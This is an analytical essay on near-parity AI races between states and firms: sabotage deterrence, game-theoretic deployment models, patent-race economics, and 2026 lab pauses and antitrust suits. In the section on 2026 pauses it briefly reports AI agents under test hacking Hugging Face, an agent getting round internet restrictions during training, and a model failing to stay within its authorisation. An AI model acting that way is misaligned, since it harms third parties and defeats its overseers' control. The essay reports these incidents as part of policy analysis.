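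A state that holds back from a bid for dominance can keep its ordinary AI industry. This strengthens deterrence, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the industry is worth 10 to the state, dominating its rivals would be worth another 100, and successful sabotage would cause the state to lose the industry. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the bid, then bidding is worth 100 × (1 - *s*) - 10*s* more than holding back, which is positive unless *s* is above about 91 percent. If holding back also meant giving up the industry, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assume, a bid would be worthwhile at any *s* below 100 percent.

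Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. MAIM starts as denial, which strategists usually consider more stable. But if sabotage only delays a project, denial may be too weak to deter a bid for world domination, and states would have to add punishment. In the example, if the rival also did other damage worth 200 whenever a bid failed, sabotage would have to work only about a third of the time. The threat would deter much better, but carrying it out would mean something close to war.

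Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even against a state that can't be deterred. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it ignored warnings and small attacks, other states would know that it couldn't be deterred and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would really pursue dominance at all costs. That may be true of a government that is reasonably secure, but one that expects its rival to achieve dominance first might take enormous risks.

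MAIM also requires governments to believe in it beforehand, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress. A government that regards superintelligence as a fantasy won't fear its rival's project or expect anyone to attack its own. Hendrycks and Khoja think that many analysts in the American security services already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are just as alert. But analysts don't decide whether to attack. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

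In the United States, the AI projects belong to private companies. A president who took China's threats seriously would still have to make those companies stop, and could be accused at home of giving in to blackmail. Abecassis thinks governments might let their companies continue because they feared interfering would make them lose the race.

### What near-parity changes

Near-parity makes the threat of sabotage more mutual. If China sabotaged an American project, the United States could respond in kind, because China has valuable projects too. Russia has much less AI to lose, so the United States would have to respond to Russian sabotage with some other kind of attack, which could escalate more easily. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that states in Russia's position might even choose preventive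 war.

Nearly equal powers also have less to fear from each other's progress. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, accepted that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if they were confident the capability gap would stay small, but warned that faster progress could widen it.

Sabotage can put a near-peer in the lead, however. If the follower is six months behind and delays the leader by nine, it ends up three months ahead. The leader will find it hard to believe that the attack was purely defensive, and may sabotage the follower's project to regain its lead. If this delays the follower by nine months too, the original leader is again six months ahead. Two governments that expected this exchange would have little reason to start it, unless they wanted to slow AI development for both.

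Arnold fears a worse spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. That danger is real but probably smaller than the one posed by vulnerable nuclear missiles. Wrecking a data centre doesn't destroy the rival's missiles or hackers, so the victim can still respond. Striking first would help mainly if the attacker were so close to success that it could finish its own AI project before the victim responded.

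Near-parity shortens the leader's warning of a bid by the follower. A leader that is five years ahead has plenty of time to notice the follower catching up, but one that is four months ahead has to watch the follower almost as closely as the follower watches it. A follower that is close behind, however, has more time before the leader can pull far ahead. Suppose again that the leader switches overnight from four-month doublings to monthly ones, and that the follower does the same after its usual lag. With a seven-month lag, the leader will be eight times as capable as the follower in about 1.7 months. With a four-month lag, this will take about 2.7 months, and with a two-month lag, the ratio will never rise above 4.

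Even 2.7 months would give the follower little time. Its spies would have to notice the acceleration and convince their leaders that it was real. The leaders would then have to try a small act of sabotage and wait to see whether the project stopped before doing anything worse. A government that thought it had only a few weeks left would be tempted to skip the small act and start with a more damaging one.

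## Deploying first: models of the race between states

A government that fears losing an AI race may rush to deploy its own system first instead of attacking its rival. That system might then escape human control and ruin both countries. No state has yet faced this choice with AGI, so most arguments about it rely on mathematical models. The models differ mainly on whether a worse possible catastrophe would make states more careful.

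### Cutting corners in a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones start from. Several teams race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 - *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

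Suppose two such teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.7. The follower would do so because losing is worth nothing to it, so the leader has to lower its safety level too. The leader is secure only when its level is down to 0.3, where the risk of disaster is 70 percent. The follower could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

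In general, the winner's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in the example doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6. If the two teams are exactly equal, neither takes any precautions.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas in the model give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability, μ | Enmity, *e* | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
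|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ makes races safer because teams differ more in capability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the last row shows that letting teams see each other's capabilities can also reduce the risk when they are less hostile.

All this assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a chance of winning that rises with the margin. How fast it rises depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. If two states are equally capable, and one drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of them, the reckless state wins 73 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 99 percent of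 the time when *m* is 5. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, states that discover a large gap take fewer risks, and this outweighs the extra risks taken by states that discover a small one.

Decisiveness matters even more at exact parity. Solving their model for two fully hostile states that know they are equal gives a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is below 2. The chance of disaster is therefore zero at *m* = 2, 50 percent at *m* = 4 and 90 percent at *m* = 20. Equal capability is very dangerous in this model only if a slight advantage is enough to settle the race.

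A follower may be more dangerous when it is slightly behind than when it is level. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, states can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower will use one while still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, predict that risk rises as a race becomes closer.

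### From a dilemma to a question of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, simplifies the choice further. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One is certain to develop AGI first and gets a benefit *A*, while the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. Their chances of being first are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

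Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 percent. A country can then expect the following:

| What the countries do | Its payoff if *c* = 1 | Its payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. When *c* is 3, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. The game changes when *c* exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, before the cost. That gain is (0.5 - *x*) × (*A* - *B*), which is 2 here.

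A larger loss from the danger (*c*) does not restrain a country that is sure its rival will accelerate. If *c* were 100, accelerating would give the country a payoff of -94 and holding back would give it -96, so it would still gain 2 by accelerating. The size of the loss affects its decision only if its own restraint might prevent the danger. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, the payoffs imply that the country should hold back when *q* × *c* is greater than 2. It would need to be 67 percent confident that its rival would hold back if *c* were 3, but only 2 percent confident if *c* were 100.

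Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that invest in round after round until AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace throughout and *c* is 1, mutual restraint is stable only if the baseline pace earns more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. The difference has to be about 0.1 per round if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10 percent, and 1 per round if that chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Careful development also probably would not earn more during that time, since a country that moves faster may have better AI products to sell.

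### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the moment when two states can deploy AGI and each fears that the other will do it first. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability *p*, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are:

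- for the state that deploys first, (1 - *S*)*pV* - (1 - *p*)*D* - *I*;
- for the other state, *SpV* - (1 - *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 - *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because an unsafe AGI would harm both states regardless of which one deployed it. The loss therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, and going first is better when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 - 2*S*)*p*). If *I* is 1, *S* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, this threshold is 2, whatever the value of *D*.

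A state that simply weighed the costs and benefits of deployment would wait much longer. It would break even when *V* reached (*I* + (1 - *p*)*D*)/((1 - *S*)*p*).

| Loss from catastrophe, *D* | Threshold for deploying first | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

Between the two values a state deploys at an expected loss, and Tan calls this range the suicide region. If *V* is 6 and *D* is 10, for example, going first is worth 3 - 5 - 1 = -3, while going second is worth -5. Each state prefers to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. The region widens from 10 to 100 as *D* rises from 10 to 100. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the break-even value from the threshold, which reverses the sign, but the region does widen.)

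The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because a state whose AI is unsafe also fails to get the prize. If *p* fell to 0.1, the threshold would rise from 2 to 10. Tan assumes that *p* rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Such research would shrink the suicide region considerably. For example, with *D* at 10 and *p* at 0.9, the threshold is about 1.1 and the break-even value is about 2.2.

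Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not attack can expect peace. Waiting is then worth 0, so a first strike makes sense only above the break-even value, which rises with the harm a war would do. This describes only nuclear powers that feel secure. In Schelling's game with vulnerable forces, a government certain of being attacked would strike first even though the war would be a disaster for it. Tan's race resembles that game when each side is certain that the other is about to act.

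### If the rival might hold back

Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the paper covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, whereas the RAND model covers the choice of whether to start racing. The distinction is reasonable, but a state that has raced through years of research may still hesitate to deploy.

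The paper does not work out what happens if the rival only might deploy. The following calculation is an extension of Tan's model and not one of its results. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits, and let *S* be 0. The expected loss from waiting is then *r*(1 - *p*)*D*, so deploying is better only if *pV* - *I* exceeds (1 - *r*)(1 - *p*)*D*. With *I* at 1 and *p* at 0.5, the thresholds are:

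| Chance that the rival deploys anyway, *r* | Threshold if *D* = 10 | Threshold if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The cancellation is complete only in the first row. When *D* is 100, even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold sixfold. The RAND game likewise weights the harm from a catastrophe by the chance that restraint would prevent it.

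Each government's choice also depends on what it expects of the other. If *V* is 5 and *D* is 10, a state should deploy if it thinks *r* is above 70 percent and otherwise wait. Two governments will both wait if they expect restraint from each other and both deploy if they expect haste, even though the technology and its dangers are the same. Much of Tan's suicide region is therefore a coordination game like the one Abraham and colleagues describe.

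A close race can raise or lower the threshold. A rival five years behind cannot deploy next month, and Tan accepts that a leader sure of this would go back to weighing costs and benefits. A rival four months behind is harder to ignore. But a near-peer that loses by four months might still keep much of the prize, by catching up quickly or relying on its nuclear weapons to avoid domination. If its share, *S*, were 0.4 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 2 to 10, even if the rival were certain to deploy.

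Governments can also badly misjudge *r*. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany's program had progressed. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Project scientists calculated that this was improbable, but some remained uneasy until after the first test. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the Americans went ahead with the test.

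### The saviour premium

Tan then drops the assumption that the two states' systems are equally safe and considers a state that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If that state expects the rival to deploy, it has another reason to go first, to prevent the system it considers more dangerous from determining everyone's fate. Tan calls this reason the saviour premium, which equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety.

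A small difference in estimated safety can greatly lower the threshold for deploying. Suppose a state puts the chance that its own system is safe at 50 percent and the chance that its rival's is safe at 45 percent. If *D* is 10, the premium is 0.5 and the threshold falls from 2 to 1. If *D* is 100, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to -8, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The governments most afraid of catastrophe could then be the most eager to deploy. At least one government is mistaken if both believe their own system is the safer one.

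The premium also depends on whether the rival is ready to deploy. If the state in the example thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that it is, the state's threshold at *D* = 100 rises from -8 to 47. Fear of catastrophe gives the state a reason to deploy only if it thinks *r* is above about 91 percent. Tan's real examples of this reasoning are the heads of AI companies, who have said that they need to be at the frontier because less careful developers would otherwise lead. Their statements are evidence that people find the argument persuasive, but not that a government would act on it.

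A limited AI disaster might slow the race more than Tan expects, provided that both governments took it seriously and each knew that the other did. Tan doubts that such a warning would frighten states into cooperating, because it would raise each state's estimate of *D*, which cancels out, and could even speed up the race through the saviour premium. But it would probably also lower each state's estimate of *p*, which would raise the threshold. If each government thought that the other had been frightened too, it would also lower its estimate of *r*.

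### Making haste expensive, or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is liability, under which a state would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI and lose it if the system proved unsafe. Because only the state that deploys would pay, this cost does not cancel out. In the example with *D* at 10, a deposit of 20 would raise the threshold from 2 to 22. A planner who counted both states' losses would use the same threshold, so Tan recommends a deposit of 2*D*.

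Under the paper's formula, the deposit is forfeited only if the AI is unsafe, but the text proposes forfeiting it for any launch without an independent safety certificate. The second rule would require a smaller deposit, since 10 would be enough to raise the threshold to 22. It would also be easier to enforce, because nobody could collect a fine after an unsafe AI had ended civilisation. Tan admits that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers liability most useful against disasters that people would survive. Even then, liability suits companies better than great powers, because a court can seize a company's deposit but no authority could take one from the United States or China without its consent.

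The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that promises part of the winner's gains to others. With equal shares, going first would bring no advantage. The follower would need nearly half even for a moderate catastrophe, about 45 percent if *D* is 10 and 49.5 percent if *D* is 100. Promising the follower a quarter would raise the threshold only from 2 to 4. Any such promise also faces the commitment problem.

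### Adding sabotage and preemptive strikes

In these models, a state cannot interfere with its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds that possibility. It begins with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Of the additions, only risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

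Root's result for repeated play is more pessimistic than that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that repetition can support restraint. Repetition helps only if a state can later punish a rival that cheated it. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike could remove that ability.

Sabotage would also affect the decision to deploy. If a state could damage its rival's project enough to cut *r* from 90 to 50 percent, its own threshold in the extended version of Tan's model would rise from 3 to 7 when *D* is 10, giving it less reason to hurry. But the rival might deploy early for fear of losing its system to further sabotage.

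### A pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) argues that states could choose a moratorium on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In its model, each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

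For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following values of *C* above which pausing is the better choice:

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive, because a state that races is less sure it will win by moving fast.

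The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, does not cancel out here because a state that pauses can still win. In the first row, it has an 18 percent chance of winning against an equal rival that races. Its safe victory would prevent the rival's dangerous one, so pausing cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. If *C* is high enough, that reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning that racing offers. If a paused state could not win, *C* would cancel out as it does in Tan's model, and a state facing a racing rival would always race.

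This makes the "moratorium" less strict than its name suggests. If both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, but without risk. The model compares reckless development with careful development that always succeeds, so it is of little use for assessing a permanent ban or precautions that might fail.

The formulas also imply that parity makes a joint pause possible at a lower *C* but less secure. Suppose the conditions in the first row hold, but one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost a state gets from racing. The leader will pause whatever the follower does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the follower will keep racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other. If the states are equal, they could begin a joint pause when *C* is 1.6, but until *C* reaches 8.9, either would abandon it if it expected the other to race.

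Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. These are signs of concern, but funding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. They note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind.

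### The numbers that nobody has

Nobody has measured the chance that an AGI deployed in a hurry would be safe. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In these surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. These are opinions about a technology that does not exist yet, and they do not distinguish between a system that a state rushes out and one that it tests for two more months.

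It is equally unclear how governments would compare defeat with catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building enforceable limits into AI chips, includes a race model in which the two are equally bad. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were modeled as less bad than catastrophe, states might be more willing to break an agreement and race, because they would have less to fear from losing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the same change lowers enmity and makes the race safer. The results differ because the teams in that model are already racing and choose only how carefully to do it.

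Developers could estimate how many weeks they would save by skipping safety tests. But nobody knows how much those weeks would improve a state's chance of winning, which *x* and *m* represent, or how much the loser would keep. The value of *r* is even harder to estimate because it depends on a decision that the rival may not have made yet and may change depending on what it expects the first state to do.

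## Rivalry among firms of nearly equal capability

Every few months, AI firms have to choose between racing and holding back, though with less at stake than states would have with AGI. Their policies, prospectuses and public statements give some evidence of how they choose.

### What a firm can do with a short lead

A firm that is briefly ahead can release its model before rivals are ready. It can sign customers to long contracts, hire its rivals' engineers, buy a company its rivals depend on, or lobby for rules that suit it. It can also use the model to help design its successor.

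An early release is preemptive deployment, and the rival loses only the chance to be first. Long contracts harm the rival slightly more, because they take away customers it might have won later with a better product. Rushing a release can also hurt the firm itself. In February 2023 Google rushed to announce its chatbot Bard after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. A promotional clip contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

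Hiring researchers and buying companies look more like strikes, since they weaken the rival as well as help the firm. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to its models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. But the victim can usually recover from such a move. Windsurf could offer its users other companies' models, and when Meta hired away OpenAI researchers that summer, OpenAI raised pay to keep the rest. Neither firm had to fear suddenly losing its ability to respond, the fear that makes a military first strike tempting.

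Lobbying can do more lasting damage because the government enforces the result. A safety rule that only a very rich company can afford to follow could force out a smaller competitor as effectively as sabotage.

Using a model for research resembles a strike less than the other uses of a lead do, because it takes nothing from anyone. It may still be the most important use, since only it could make the lead grow by itself.

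### When followers give up and when they fight

Economists have studied similar contests as patent races, in which several firms pay for research and the first to succeed gets a patent worth far more than second place. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that the outcome depends on whether the follower can overtake the leader. If it can't, it may give up even when it is only slightly behind. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) also found that a firm far enough ahead can win against a rival that doesn't try.

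Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to finish. Each step costs 10 and takes a month, and neither lab can go faster. The leader has five steps left and the follower six. The leader will certainly finish, because it gains 100 for a cost of 50. The follower would spend 60 to finish a month after the leader and win nothing, so it quits immediately, and the leader can then take its time, including on safety work.

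Now suppose luck plays a part and the prize goes to the first lab to make two breakthroughs. Before each breakthrough, both labs decide how much to spend, and each lab's chance of making it equals its share of their total spending. Working backwards from the end of the race gives these amounts:

| Position | First lab spends | Second lab spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, each needs two more | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
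| First lab needs one, second needs two | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Level, each needs one more | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In the last row, each lab spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so being level at that point is worth 25. The next breakthrough is worth 25 to a follower that still needs two, because it would bring the follower level. It is worth 75 to the leader, the difference between winning the prize and being level. The leader spends three times as much as the follower and makes the next breakthrough 75 percent of the time. But the follower still competes, and if it catches up, total spending rises from 19 to 50. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in a later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows.

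AI development looks much more like the second example. First place among American firms has changed hands within weeks, and the firms that lost it kept spending. AI development could come to resemble the first example if one firm automated its research and its rivals lost any hope of catching up. Those rivals might then sell themselves, move into other products or ask for regulation.

The second example also implies that firms won't pause alone. When each lab needs two breakthroughs, competing is worth about 18 to each. If one lab sat out the next round, its rival would go ahead, and the value of its own position would fall to 1.6, a loss of 16.4. However, the second-best AI company still has a valuable business. If the loser kept 60 of the 100, the same pause would reduce the value of its position by only 6.6. A firm can therefore show some restraint in a close race if it expects to remain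 in business after losing.

### A promise to wait that depends on the lead

Anthropic's written policy closely follows the logic of these models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy AI models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made it conditional. The company explained that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

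Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, these are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

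Neither promise applies when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when the models predict the greatest temptation to cut corners. The first promise also requires clear evidence about other companies' unreleased AI systems, which a near-peer will seldom have.

The change may have affected the policy's wording more than Anthropic's conduct. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by someone at the company who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

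From February to June 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic acted as a leader should under the policy, but the estimate of how much lead it gave up comes from its own chief executive.

### The pauses of 2026

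OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. In July, AI agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

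Later that month, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

On 12 September, between the August and September pauses, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anderson Morris explains in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly but not to stop training them. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes his view that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed giving independent evaluators permanent access to AI companies, coordinating the pace among companies and democratic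 governments, and seeking agreement with China.

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right. A company gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down, so the promise about evaluators is better evidence of restraint. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

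Anthropic went further in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved its security and the model's alignment with human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

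UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more employees. It said it would extend the delay if its security was still not good enough in January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research.

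OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed no way to enforce the limits. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that they said the September pause had caused serious competitive harm, and adds that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

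#### How much restraint this was

Two of the industry's closest rivals held back work they could have done, which the simplest race models do not predict. But Tech Trenches gives good reasons to be sceptical of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay probably did happen, since Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off a training run for more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties.

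OpenAI's pauses are easier to confirm because they followed incidents that outsiders knew about, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence of what a firm does without an accident. They suggest a difference between firms and the states in Tan's model, where a catastrophe hurts both sides whichever one causes it. When OpenAI's agents hack another company, OpenAI, not Anthropic, faces most of the lawsuits and investigations and loses most of the customers. That gives OpenAI a selfish reason to slow down, but it would have no selfish reason to worry more than its rivals about an AI disaster that killed everyone.

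Anthropic's autumn delay fits this explanation less well, since no accident came before it. But better protection against theft is also in the company's commercial interest, because a competitor with a stolen copy of its next model could catch up without paying for the research.

The firms also may not have acted entirely alone. In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If each firm had reason to expect some restraint from the others, the pauses are weaker evidence against the race models, in which rivals can cooperate when they trust each other.

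Competition can also encourage caution. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in such practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that it works best for the leading firm and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that a company doing this encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to be careful.

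### Why a joint slowdown raises antitrust questions

An agreement to slow down could benefit the labs even if it made nobody safer. Suppose the two labs in the last row of the table agree to spend 12.5 each instead of 25. Each still has an even chance of winning and saves 12.5. In the real industry, customers would wait longer for better products. Each lab would also be tempted to cheat. By secretly raising its spending to about 23, it could increase its chance of winning to 65 percent and end up about 4 better off than if it had kept the agreement.

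On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer to slow down and Altman's reply as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

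A court would still have to find that the firms had actually agreed to slow down. Firms can each slow down independently because they face the same danger, and publicly praising a competitor's essay does not clearly amount to promising to train fewer models.

Antitrust officials have been sceptical that AI companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited the laboratories to bring him specific concerns. A 2014 government statement indicates that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack, without breaking the law. It does not settle whether they may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they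 release them, which pacing requires.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised a borderline case of this distinction on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's internal record of how well its successive models predict text, although he recognised that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. According to Mint's *Explained*, he proposed that developers agree not to cross certain thresholds on this and other measures until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The data might help regulators set a limit, but a private agreement to respect it would be an agreement about output.

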